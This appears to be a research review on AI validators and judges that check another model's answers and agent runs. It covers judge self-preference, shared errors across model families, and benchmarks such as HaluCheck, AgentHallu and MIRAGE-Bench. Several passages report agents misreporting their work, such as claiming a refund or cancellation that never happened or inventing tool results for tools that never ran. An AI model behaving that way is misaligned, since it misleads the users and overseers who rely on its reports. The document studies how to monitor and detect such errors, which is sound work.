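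In the same study, Qwen's judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than other families' answers, while Yi's judge showed almost no such gap. This comparison is misleading because Qwen's answers were also the best and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points.

Not every judge favours its own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found almost no favouritism in some older Claude models, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted. These studies measure rankings and scores, whereas a validator has to decide whether the evidence supports a claim. A model could rank its own answer too highly and still notice that the answer gives the wrong refund limit. Jin and colleagues' results are more relevant to validators, because every answer in their comparison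 was known to be wrong.

### How often do different families make the same mistake?

A validator from another family helps less if both models have learned the same false claim, which can happen when they train on many of the same web pages. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes in two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In the second, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

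More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Adding more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, which was lower than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

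Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the problem, because they offer only a few wrong answers and some are more tempting than others. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined a more open task, in which models named software packages that do not exist. On average, two models shared only 22 per cent of their combined invented names. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared 18 per cent, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, from different companies, shared 34 per cent.

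Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for how tempting each wrong answer was. They also tested whether similar responses predict which of 38 models will fail together. To measure similarity, they compressed pairs of models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts, since texts with shared patterns compress better together. After they adjusted for the mix of characters in the text, average agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, where 0 is chance. Choosing a dissimilar model may therefore roughly halve the excess agreement without removing it.

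#### What shared beliefs cost

The share of answers that are wrong and get past the validator is:

undetected errors = primary model's error rate × validator's miss rate

If the primary model is wrong on 10 per cent of answers and the validator misses 20 per cent of the errors, 2 per cent of all answers contain an undetected error. That share rises to 6 per cent if the validator misses 60 per cent of the errors because it tends to make the same mistakes as the primary model.

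The miss rate would reach 60 per cent if half of the errors came from shared beliefs and the validator missed all of those, along with 20 per cent of the rest:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60%

Before choosing a validator, a company can test for this problem by collecting questions that the primary model got wrong, putting them to each candidate without showing the original answers, and counting how often the candidate makes the same mistake. If the validator will have documents to work from, the company should repeat the test with those documents, because they may correct the shared mistake.

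### Unseen questions and unseen models in Arabic

*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with separate tests for new questions and new primary models. The training data had 4,705 Arabic answers from five models, including Claude Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Fanar, an Arabic model. One test used the same five models' answers to 206 new questions. The other also had 206 new questions, but the answers came from two models that were absent from the training data.

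The table gives AUROC in per cent for some of the entries. Teams could check their systems on the development set before the final test on new questions. The organisers supplied ARBERT as a baseline.

| Entry | Development set | New questions | New questions and new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| REGLAT | 94.1 | 77.2 | 74.5 |
| ARBERT | 92.1 | 76.4 | 72.1 |
| AyahVerse | 92.2 | 76.3 | 73.0 |
| NAMAA | 92.6 | 76.0 | 76.7 |
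| Sense | 94.2 | 74.6 | 72.0 |
| Scalar_NITK | 81.5 | 64.9 | 68.0 |

The average score across all 11 entries, including four baselines, fell from 71.8 on the first test to 69.1 on the second, which used new models. Nine of the 11 did worse. The best scores on the two tests were closer, at 77.2 and 76.7, but they belong to different teams, so they don't show how much any one entry's score changed. The results suggest a small loss, but its size is uncertain because the second test had only 412 answers and each score could easily be off by about five points.

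The drop from the development set to the new questions was much larger, at 17 points for REGLAT. The development set mixed two collections of questions, while the final tests used only HalluScore, whose builders selected questions that consistently triggered hallucinations, so the drop reflects harder questions as well as new ones. *HalluScore* (2026) reports that many models hallucinated on the same questions, with overlaps of 62 to 67 per cent for pairs from the Claude, DeepSeek and Grok families.

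The competition's rules limited systems to 13 billion parameters and excluded search and retrieval. Most entries on these two tests were small classifiers trained on questions and answers. Their results may not apply to a large validator that can read the refund policy.

### One invented artist, 4,900 times

An older experiment covered a wide range of primary models but little variety in their errors. In *Good Parenting is all you need* (October 2024), Kwartler, Berman and Aqrawi asked seven models to write a blog post about "the Danish artist Flipfloppidy", who does not exist. Each model also reviewed posts by all seven, including its own, with 100 runs for each of the 49 writer-reviewer pairs (4,900 in total).

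Llama3-70B identified the invention in 98 per cent of cases and Mixtral-8x7B in 55 per cent, while Gemma-7B found none in several pairings. The researchers describe the detection rates of the stronger models, including versions of GPT-4, as near-perfect. In one example, the small Llama3-8B correctly objected to a post by GPT-4 Turbo.

These rates are weak evidence of how well a reviewer catches other errors. A reviewer asked to look for hallucinations only had to notice that it knew nothing about the artist. It would have needed to know the correct birth year to find a wrong one in a post about a real Danish painter, such as Asger Jorn. Models are also unlikely to have learned the same false belief about a name the researchers made up, so the test left out shared errors, which a second model is most likely to miss.

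The experiment included no posts about real artists, so specificity cannot be calculated, and a reviewer that objected to everything would have had a perfect detection rate. Repeating the test 4,900 times made the detection rates for this one error more precise but did not test any other errors. A test of 4,900 different artists, half of them real, would have been far more informative.

### Can a weaker validator check a stronger primary model?

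A weaker validator has a reasonable chance of judging an answer correctly when it is given the evidence. It needs no prior information about a shop's refund limit to detect that "45 days" contradicts a supplied policy of 30 days. In the test of claims with supplied evidence, the cheap classifier Jev came within a point of GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy, although it passed more unsupported claims than Astra did.

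*Grounding Probes* (2026) suggests that evidence also makes a detector less dependent on the primary model. Its detector uses the internal activations of a second model that reads the answer. When the researchers left one of RAGTruth's six primary models out of training and tested the detector on that model's answers, the detector's score changed by only 0.003 on average. But RAGTruth's primary models are from 2023, and newer ones may make subtler errors. This may partly explain why Bespoke-MiniCheck did much worse on FaithBench's summaries than on RAGTruth's.

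Validation is much harder when the validator has to rely on its own knowledge. Lu and colleagues found that validators helped less with factual recall than with logic and mathematics, because checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it. Kim and colleagues found that when judges used their own answers as the answer key, each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted errors it shared with them. It also underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

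Zhou and colleagues observed a similar problem when validators worked out their own solutions for comparison. On hard problems, 39 per cent of the wrongly rejected answers they examined involved a mistake in the validator's own solution. GPT-4o's advantage as a validator over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B also shrank as the primary models became stronger, because both validators missed more of the errors.

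Missing knowledge can also lead a validator to flag real things as invented. In the planted-error experiment, Song used keywords to sort 1,995 false alarms from reviewers outside the primary model's family. About 9 per cent seemed to come from the reviewer's own assumptions, and most of those claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. A company that upgrades its primary model but keeps an older validator could see more false alarms of this kind, since the new model may know about products released after the validator's training ended.

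Mathematical proofs fall somewhere in between, because a validator can check each step without having found the proof. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to very hard problems, and they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would be right about the same share that it had written correctly, so the result shows only that the models did better than that.

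## Can validators check tool calls and whole agent runs?

Many assistants can call programs, known as tools, to look up orders, issue refunds and send messages. Such an agent can make errors in its actions as well as its words, so a validator may need to read the whole trajectory: the instructions, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final reply.

Suppose a customer wants to return order 5512, a coat bought 20 days ago for £80. The shop deducts £5 for return postage. The table shows each step of a correct run and a fault that could occur at that step.

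| Step | Sound run | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | Requests order 5512 and receives "coat, £80, 20 days ago" | Requests order 5521, which belongs to another customer |
| 2. Read the policy | Receives "30 days, less £5 postage" and works out £75 | Receives the same text but concludes that postage is free |
| 3. Issue the refund | Refunds £75 | Skips this step |
| 4. Reply | "We have refunded £75" | Sends the same reply although step 3 never happened |

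The request for order 5521 is well formed and the order exists, so a format check would pass it. In step 2, the tool result is correct but the agent misreads it. If the agent skips step 3, its reply can match the reply from the sound run word for word, so a validator that reads only the reply can't tell the two runs apart.

### What a judge misses when it reads only the reply

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured this problem on a simulated refund desk much like the one above. A script handled each request correctly using seven tools. A program then changed one step and replayed the run, so the tool results stayed genuine. This produced 100 sound runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults.

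Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, judged the runs in two tests. In one, it received only the request and the reply. In the other, it received every step, with instructions to check each one against the shop's written procedure. The table shows the percentage of runs it flagged.

| Fault | Reply changes? | Request and reply only | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34 | 100 |
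| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34 | 100 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74 | 100 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76 | 100 |
| Stops before acting | Yes | 100 | 96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50 | 18 |
| None (sound run) | – | 33 | 0 |

A detection rate of 76 per cent looks respectable, but the reply-only judge can't have detected any of the first four faults, because it received exactly the same text as for the sound run. It simply flagged some kinds of reply often, including 13 of 17 sound full-price refunds. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with the sound run it came from:

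paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their sound originals flagged

For the first four faults, paired discrimination was 0 for the reply-only judge and 1 for the step-checking judge. It is also low for a judge that flags almost everything. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it a sensitivity of 99 per cent but a paired discrimination of about zero.

Seeing the agent's steps barely helped the judge detect invented promises, though the test included only four. Paired discrimination was 0.16 for the reply-only judge and 0.18 for the step-checking judge. The step-checking judge caught one promise, a voucher, in all eight runs, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that no tool result mentioned. The judge approved all six steps and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92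 per cent. A company that uses a step-checking validator may still need to check the claims in the reply separately.

The judge's results depended on its instructions as well as on the evidence it saw. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its paired discrimination on the first four faults was 0.69 instead of 1. It still caught every refund that was for the wrong amount or was made without an eligibility check, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy.

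These results come from one simulated desk with one planted fault per run. When Qwen2.5-14B handled 60 requests itself, a rule-based checker found 13 runs that had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only six of them, although it had flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded like a resolution. None of the planted faults followed this pattern. The same model produced and judged these runs, so the judge may also have missed some early stops because it shared the agent's mistakes.

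The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The judge raised no false alarms in 100 sound runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent. If 5 per cent of real runs contained a fault, a false-alarm rate of 3.6 per cent would reduce the judge's precision to about 55 per cent.

### Checking a decision before the agent acts

A validator that checks only the final reply will find a wrong refund after the money has gone. It could instead check each decision before the tool runs. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested judges on single decisions of this kind. They ran agents in six simulated environments, including websites and an office, and saved the agent's full input at moments when hallucinations were likely. They then had different models choose the next action from the same input.

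A judge decided whether each action was faithful to the instructions, the run's history and what the agent could currently see. In one case, an agent tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the window still showed Mike Chen. The agent assumed the switch had worked and sent Mike a message about Mark's password. The message text was fine, so detecting the error required comparing the action with the screen.

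The main judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, labelled actions as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. On 160 samples, it agreed with human labels 75.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.9 per cent for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On hallucinated actions alone, accuracy was 79 per cent for o4-mini, 90 per cent for Claude and 81 per cent for Gemini.

A validator in use would probably do worse, because Zhang and colleagues wrote a separate judge prompt for each known type of trap. A prompt might include, for instance, the fact that the agent had just received a question it couldn't answer. A shop's validator would have to detect problems without such hints. False alarms would also add up over a run, as they do in claim-by-claim checking, because each decision gets its own check.

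### Are whole runs harder to check than text?

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on text and agent runs. Their benchmark, HaluCheck, came out in November 2026 and contains 42,980 pairs, each with a sound case and a version of it with a planted error. The English and Chinese parts come from separate sources and are not translations of each other.

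The text cases are mostly Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. Language models swapped names, changed numbers or added invented details. A smaller set describes people and things that do not exist.

For the agent cases, the researchers took trajectories from five public collections and built the errors as follows:

1. A model altered one turn of the run. The agent might now plan from an unsupported assumption, make a wrong tool call or misread a result.
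2. The model adjusted the later turns to fit, so that the run remained coherent.
3. Three models from different developers scored the altered run, and the researchers kept it only if all three scores were high enough.

In one altered run, a database returned an author's ID as 5 and the agent reported it as 8. The researchers graded errors as obvious, moderate or subtle.

Half the test cases in each language are sound, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives percentage accuracy for ten of the 14 models. The text columns cover only passages and answers about real things.

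| Model | English text | English runs | Chinese text | Chinese runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 72.3 | 84.4 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5 | 72.1 | 77.6 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1 | 65.8 | 68.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.0 | 68.5 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.3 | 70.7 | 63.4 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.6 |
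| Qwen3-235B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 63.1 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 52.8 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 66.6 | 52.8 | 54.9 |

The best accuracy on runs was 72.36 per cent in English, from GPT-5.4, and 64.55 per cent in Chinese, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qiu and colleagues conclude that runs are harder to check than text, but in English most of the 14 models scored higher on runs, Qwen3-8B by almost 13 points. The models that did best on text did score lower on runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro by nearly 13 points.

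One likely reason is that the text task tests factuality and the agent task tests faithfulness. One text case claimed that Samsung's television service runs on webOS, and a model could detect the error only if it knew that Samsung uses Tizen. In the agent case about the author's ID, the correct number was in the trajectory. A small model may lack the knowledge for the first case but still manage to compare the two numbers in the second.

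The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't measure how much harder tool use makes a validator's job. But a text score is a poor guide to choosing a validator for agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.4 by more than 13 points on English text, but the two scored almost the same on English agent runs.

The scoring rule also affects the comparison, because models earned half a mark for answering "uncertain". GPT-5-mini gave that answer for 56 per cent of the English text cases but fewer than 1 per cent of the English runs. When it gave a verdict on English text, it was right about 84 per cent of the time, so its overall score of 65.3 partly reflects how often it answered "uncertain".

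#### Why were the Chinese scores so low?

On Chinese runs, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 45.55 and 54.90 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 50.00, the score a program would get by giving every run the same verdict. Poor Chinese probably does not explain these low scores, since models from Chinese developers also scored close to 50 and several of them did much better on Chinese text.

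The quality of the test cases may explain a little of the gap. People who inspected a sample judged 84 per cent of the alterations to Chinese runs valid, compared with 92 per cent for English runs. But even if every invalid alteration had left a sound run with the wrong label, a perfect validator would have scored about 92 per cent on the Chinese runs. The Chinese and English runs also came from different collections, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of language.

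#### Reasoning, search and fine-tuning

Qiu and colleagues also tried three ways of improving the models. Reasoning before giving a verdict helped five Qwen3 models find and correct errors in text about real things. When the text was about invented people and things, reasoning made them flag more cases and answer "uncertain" less often.

Web search generally helped more than reasoning. Weaker models gained the most from it, but some still did worse with search than the best models without it. The researchers discuss both methods only for text. Search would probably help less with agent runs, since a web page can't show whether an agent misread order 5512.

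The HaluCheck researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 5,000 examples each of Chinese text, English text and English agent runs. The models improved on HaluCheck's own test cases, which did not overlap with the training examples. On outside tests, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent runs. The researchers suspect that the errors and contexts in the outside tests differed too much from the synthetic training data. A company that trains a validator on planted faults should therefore set aside real faulty runs for testing, even if the validator does well on new planted faults.

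### Finding the first bad step

Someone repairing an agent needs to know where it went wrong. If the refund assistant looks up the wrong order, 5521, in step 1, every later step may follow correctly from that order. The error in the final amount then comes from step 1.

On HaluCheck's English runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at locating errors, identifying the first bad step in 76 per cent of the hallucinated runs it had flagged. This score excludes hallucinated runs that the model missed. If a model flagged 80 per cent of hallucinated runs and identified the first bad step in 76 per cent of those, it would locate the error in about 61 per cent of all hallucinated runs.

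*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) is a harder test. It contains 693 runs from seven agent systems, with an average of 7.6 steps and naturally occurring errors. A run counts as hallucinated if its final answer is wrong, as it was in 443 runs. People labelled the responsible step, defined as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer. Their initial labels agreed 78 per cent of the time.

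A refund desk needs a different definition, because this one would count a run as sound if the agent issued the right refund, even without checking eligibility.

The table shows how often, in per cent, each of three models found the responsible step, and the average for the five proprietary models tested. All the models date from 2025.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average of five |
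|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 57.6 | 64.4 | 44.9 | 54.9 |
| Wrong information from the user | 39.7 | 50.7 | 43.8 | 47.9 |
| Retrieval | 26.8 | 45.1 | 30.5 | 34.6 |
| Planning | 31.3 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| Tool use | 4.9 | 14.6 | 19.4 | 11.6 |
| All | 32.7 | 41.1 | 33.4 | 35.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro found 41.1 per cent of the steps overall, well above the 8.7 per cent that random guessing would find. But its result for tool use was 14.6 per cent. The 11.6 per cent for tool use in the paper's summary is the average of the five models.

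Tool use may be difficult to check partly because of how researchers label missing actions. In 32 of the 103 tool-use cases, the agent had failed to make a required call, so there was no faulty call to point to. Mohammadi's step-checking judge had a similar problem. When it detected a fault in a step the agent had carried out, it located the fault in all 209 cases. For runs that stopped too early, it often gave a step number beyond the end of the run, which counted as a miss. A validator for refunds may therefore need separate fields for "wrong step" and "missing step".

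AgentHallu's scores are much lower than HaluCheck's, but the two are not directly comparable. AgentHallu counts every hallucinated run, including those the model failed to flag. It also excludes runs on which four language models fully agreed, which leaves the harder cases, and it tests older models.

#### Reading one step at a time

Liu and colleagues also gave the judge the run one step at a time and stopped as soon as it reported an error. GPT-5 then found 42.7 per cent of the steps responsible for hallucinations, up from 32.7, and DeepSeek-V3.1 found 35.9 per cent, up from 19.0. GPT-5 used about three times as many tokens this way, and neither model got better at deciding whether a run contained a hallucination. A company could check each whole run in one pass to decide whether to raise an alarm, then go through the flagged runs step by step.

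Qwen3-32B's results showed the opposite pattern when reasoning was turned on. Its macro-F1 for deciding whether a run contained a hallucination rose from 51.8 to 58.6 per cent, but its accuracy in finding the hallucinated step rose only from 21.2 to 23.5 per cent.

Longer runs were harder to diagnose. GPT-5 found the step responsible for the hallucination in 40.3 per cent of hallucinated runs with up to five steps and 23.9 per cent of those with 11 or more. Some decline is inevitable because a longer run has more steps to choose from.

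#### Do scores on planted faults predict scores on real ones?

Qiu and colleagues also ran their 14 models on AgentHallu and calculated the correlation between the models' scores on AgentHallu and HaluCheck. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship.

The correlation between accuracy on planted errors and accuracy on natural ones was 0.95 for English text but only 0.17 for English agent runs. Recall on the runs had a correlation of 0.87, so models that flagged more planted faults also tended to flag more natural ones. But a model can have high recall simply because it flags most runs. The researchers describe HaluCheck as a useful proxy for natural hallucinations. That is reasonable for English text, but a company could not use accuracy on HaluCheck's runs to predict which model would be most accurate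 on AgentHallu.

### A judge for industrial maintenance

*Beyond Final Answers*, published in May 2026, also studies naturally occurring errors. Its 225 runs come from a simulated industrial maintenance system in which separate agents fetch sensor data, identify failures, make forecasts and create work orders. In one run, a user asked whether a chiller's water flow had shown any anomalies in a particular week. The anomaly-detection tool returned nothing, but the agent that wrote the reply reported anomalies.

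People found hallucinations in 153 of the 224 runs with complete labels. A language model judge flagged 141 of these (92 per cent), but also 36 of the 71 runs without hallucinations. Its F1 was 0.855, compared with 0.812 for flagging every run. If 5 per cent of runs contained hallucinations, only about 9 per cent of the runs flagged by a judge with the same error rates would contain them. The judge also had the expected answer in its prompt, which a validator in use would not normally have.

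How often the judge identified an error depended on its type:

| Type | What happens | Found by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | An agent skips a required step or claims to have done it | 78 of 95 |
| Factual | An agent contradicts the data | 50 of 65 |
| Scope | An agent acts outside its role | 32 of 48 |
| Logical | A conclusion does not follow | 4 of 21 |
| Referential | An agent cites an earlier result that does not exist | 3 of 17 |

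Nearly half of the hallucinated runs contained more than one type of error, so the judge could flag a run for one error and miss another. It seldom identified logical and referential errors, which required it to connect several steps. There were few cases of either type, and people may also disagree about which label fits.

As a simpler warning sign, the researchers recommend checking whether the agent's reasoning was clear and justified. Hallucinations occurred in 94 per cent of runs that failed this test and 9 per cent of those that passed. The researchers propose using such signs as live monitors, but the system in the study records them only at the end of a run. Signs recorded then could be used to hold back a reply, but would come too late to stop a wrong work order.

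### Checking a run without a language model

When the correct tool results are known, ordinary software can check much of a run. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) built such a validator for simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Most of the tools always return the same result for the same call, so the validator can determine what the agent should have received. The validator makes four checks, shown here for the coat.

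| Check | Requirement | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Tools (T) | The agent executed the required calls | It called the refund tool |
| Parameters (P) | The calls used the right values | Order 5512 and £75 |
| State (S) | The system ended in the right state | The order record shows one refund of £75 |
| Answer (A) | The correct tool results support the reply | The reply says £75 |

A run is correct only if all four checks pass. The state check applies only to tasks that change something, so it doesn't apply to a weather question.

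To test the validator, Gurram had three people label 100 runs, and their labels agreed closely (kappa 0.88). The validator's verdict differed from the majority label in 18 of the 85 runs it could check. The replayed tool results supported the validator in 16 of these cases, supported the annotators in none, and were unclear in the other two.

In eight of the 18 cases, the agent ran no tool but described a plausible result. In four others, the agent correctly refused a request, for instance to book a time slot that was already taken. The annotators marked these refusals as wrong because their reference text assumed that the booking had gone ahead.

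The annotators had task descriptions, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but no correct answers to work from. Their close agreement shows that they applied the same standard, but they could not use it to tell whether a temperature came from a tool. Only one person resolved the 18 disagreements, but a reader can repeat the comparison because the tool results are reproducible.

#### Valid calls with wrong values

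Gurram also tested what happens when an agent makes a well-formed call with a wrong value. A program intercepted the first tool call and changed one value. In one example it changed London to Manchester, and the agent received the weather for the wrong city and carried on. Across 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models, changing a value raised the error rate, as measured by the deterministic validator, from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent. In pairs where the changed run executed at least one call and no call failed a format check, the rate rose from 26.3 to 71.0 per cent.

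A panel of three language models judged the same final answers against the task descriptions, and the error rate based on its verdicts rose only from 67.2 to 69.7 per cent. The experiment shows that a company could badly underestimate the harm from wrong tool calls if its validator is given only a task description and an answer. The panel did not have the correct tool results, so the experiment does not show how well it would have done with them.

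#### Results from tools that never ran

Checking only a model's final answer can be misleading. On 306 tasks, a method that looks for matching words passed 63.4 per cent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, while the deterministic validator passed 5.6 per cent. The model had executed no tool in 94 per cent of those runs, and its answers passed the word-matching check because they mentioned the right city or event.

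The software around the model caused part of the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash often wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, in effect guessing the tool's result. The software then accepted the answer and ended the run without making the call. Gurram suggests rejecting any final answer that follows an unexecuted call, which would prevent much of this problem before the reply reached a validator.

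Changing the software can also change how often an agent uses its tools. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61 per cent of runs with this software and in 93.5 per cent with a standard function-calling interface. A validator tested on one system would encounter a different mix of errors on the other, even with the same primary model.

#### What code can check in a live system

Gurram's validator is mainly a tool for testing, because it needs to know in advance what each task requires. Even in the test data, the stored list of expected calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks, so the program had to derive the requirements from the request.

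A live system can still use parts of the method. Before a refund, software can compare the order number in the tool call with the one in the customer's request. Afterwards, it can read the order record to confirm that the refund exists, without repeating the payment.

More general rules are less reliable. Gurram tried a live monitor that withheld an answer after repeated tool errors or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. On 475 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 186 answers. In a separate run without the monitor, the model got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong. A random selection of 186 tasks would be expected to include about 130 that the model got wrong.

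Rules can also fit a test too closely. Mohammadi wrote one that required the agent to follow the script's exact sequence of steps. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice instead of reading the policy, and it raised no false alarms on the 100 correct scripted runs. When a real model handled the requests, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original checker had passed. In 17 of these, the agent had broken the written procedure by handing the case to a person without checking eligibility. Others had only repeated a step, such as looking up the customer twice. A shop would have to decide which departures from its procedure matter before letting such a rule block a reply.

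## Can validators check plans, long reasoning and multi-turn conversations?

A validator can check a refund limit with one comparison against a policy page. A plan, a long argument or a late reply in a conversation can pass every such comparison and still be wrong, because its correctness also depends on how the parts fit together. The steps of a plan must be feasible in the given order and achieve its goal. Each step of a proof must follow from the steps before it. A reply in the fifth turn of a conversation may rely on a mistake the assistant made in the first.

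### A grounded plan that cannot run

This example simplifies a task from the benchmark in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026). Servers A and B are on, and each has room for three jobs. Job 1 is on A, job 2 is on B and job 3 has no server yet. The goal is to have all three jobs on A and to switch off B. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes.

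| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a job from a server | The job is on that server | The job has no server |
| Assign a job to a server | The job has no server; the server is on and has room | The job is on that server |
| Switch off a server | The server is on and has no jobs | The server is off |

Suppose a model writes this plan:

1. Switch off B, as the goal requires.
2. Remove job 2 from B, where it is now.
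3. Assign job 2 to A, which has room for three jobs.
4. Assign job 3 to A, which still has room.

The prompt supports every sentence, but the plan fails at step 1 because job 2 is still on B. Moving step 1 to the end makes the plan work. A validator that looks up each sentence separately would give both versions the same verdict.

A formal plan checker follows the state of the system instead. Let s₀ be the starting state and γ(s, a) the state that results from taking action a in state s, which exists only if the preconditions of a hold in s. The checker calculates each state from the one before:

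sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

A plan is executable if all these states exist, and valid if the last state also meets the goal. In the faulty plan, s₁ does not exist, so the plan is not executable. A plan that only assigned job 3 to A would be executable but not valid, because B would still be on.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used VAL, a checker that reads rules written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. VAL reports the first action that fails and the unmet precondition. The table compares what such a program and a language model can establish.

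| Question | Language-model validator | Formal plan checker |
|---|---|---|
| Can the plan run in this order? | A judgement that may be wrong | A definite answer under the given rules |
| Does it reach the stated goal? | A judgement that may be wrong | A definite answer under the given rules |
| Do the rules describe the real system? | May notice a missing rule | No answer |
| Is the stated goal what the user wanted? | Can compare it with the request | No answer |
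| Does any valid plan exist? | A judgement that may be wrong | No answer from one failed plan; this takes a full search or a proof |

### How often do models' plans fail a formal check?

The October 2026 benchmark has 50 tasks in five settings, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. Ten tasks are impossible. The shortest valid plans for the other 40 have between 2 and 63 actions, although the paper's conclusion gives a range of 2 to 30. The models read descriptions in ordinary English, while VAL checked their actions against PDDL rules that the models couldn't see.

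The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. These are old models without special training in reasoning, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models plan. In one setting, the model wrote a whole plan in advance. In the other, it acted one step at a time and could inspect the state at any time, but a single impossible action ended the run.

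| | Whole plan in advance | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Best success rate on solvable tasks | 77.5% (GPT-4o) | 40.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Solvable tasks on which the model tried an impossible action | 46–64%, depending on the prompting method | 66–68%, depending on the agent design |
| Impossible tasks recognised | 22 of 240 attempts | 10 of 120 attempts |

Impossible actions accounted for 89 per cent of the failed plans in the first setting and 84 per cent of the failed runs in the second. Plans that ran but missed the goal were much rarer. When acting step by step, the models inspected the state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions.

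Plan length did not predict difficulty. Package-delivery tasks needed 9 to 63 actions and block-stacking tasks only 4 to 14, but the models' plans succeeded 30 per cent of the time on each. Hospital-bed tasks needed at most 11 actions and had the lowest success rate, 28 per cent.

One agent design used a second call to its own language model as a validator to review each proposed action. The validator had the same history as the agent but could not inspect the state of the servers. Impossible actions ended 66 per cent of runs on solvable tasks with the validator and 67 per cent without it. Its rejections also used up the agent's limited number of calls, so the share of runs that hit the limit rose from 0.6 to 15 per cent. A different model that could inspect the servers might do better, but the study did not test one.

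Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues advise designers to use validators to block inapplicable actions before they run. In the server example, the software would refuse to switch off B and report that B still has a job. The experiment does not show whether the agents would then find a working plan. HaluCheck also includes planning errors, but these were screened by language models rather than a formal checker.

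### What happens when a rule checker sends work back?

*Model-Driven Requirements Configuration with Three-Valued Uncertainty Scoring* (Ibrahim, July 2026) measured how well a model recovers from such refusals, although the task was choosing software features rather than planning actions. Llama 3.1 8B received 37 short project descriptions, such as one for a small business that needs email and basic backup. For each project, the model chose requirements from a fixed list with strict rules. For example, a system might need exactly one database and at least one export format, and no feature could appear without the feature it belongs to. A program checked each choice and returned any errors for the model to correct.

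The program rejected at least one choice in 19 of the 37 cases (51.4 per cent). After the corrections, only two cases (5.4 per cent) still broke a rule, both because the model reached its limit on calls. Checking took less than 0.4 per cent of the running time.

Ibrahim worked out the 51.4 per cent from the logs, not from a separate run without the checker, by assuming that every case with a rejection would otherwise have ended with a violation. In a direct test of the same model without the checker, 64.9 per cent of the cases broke a rule, so the checker's benefit does not depend on this assumption.

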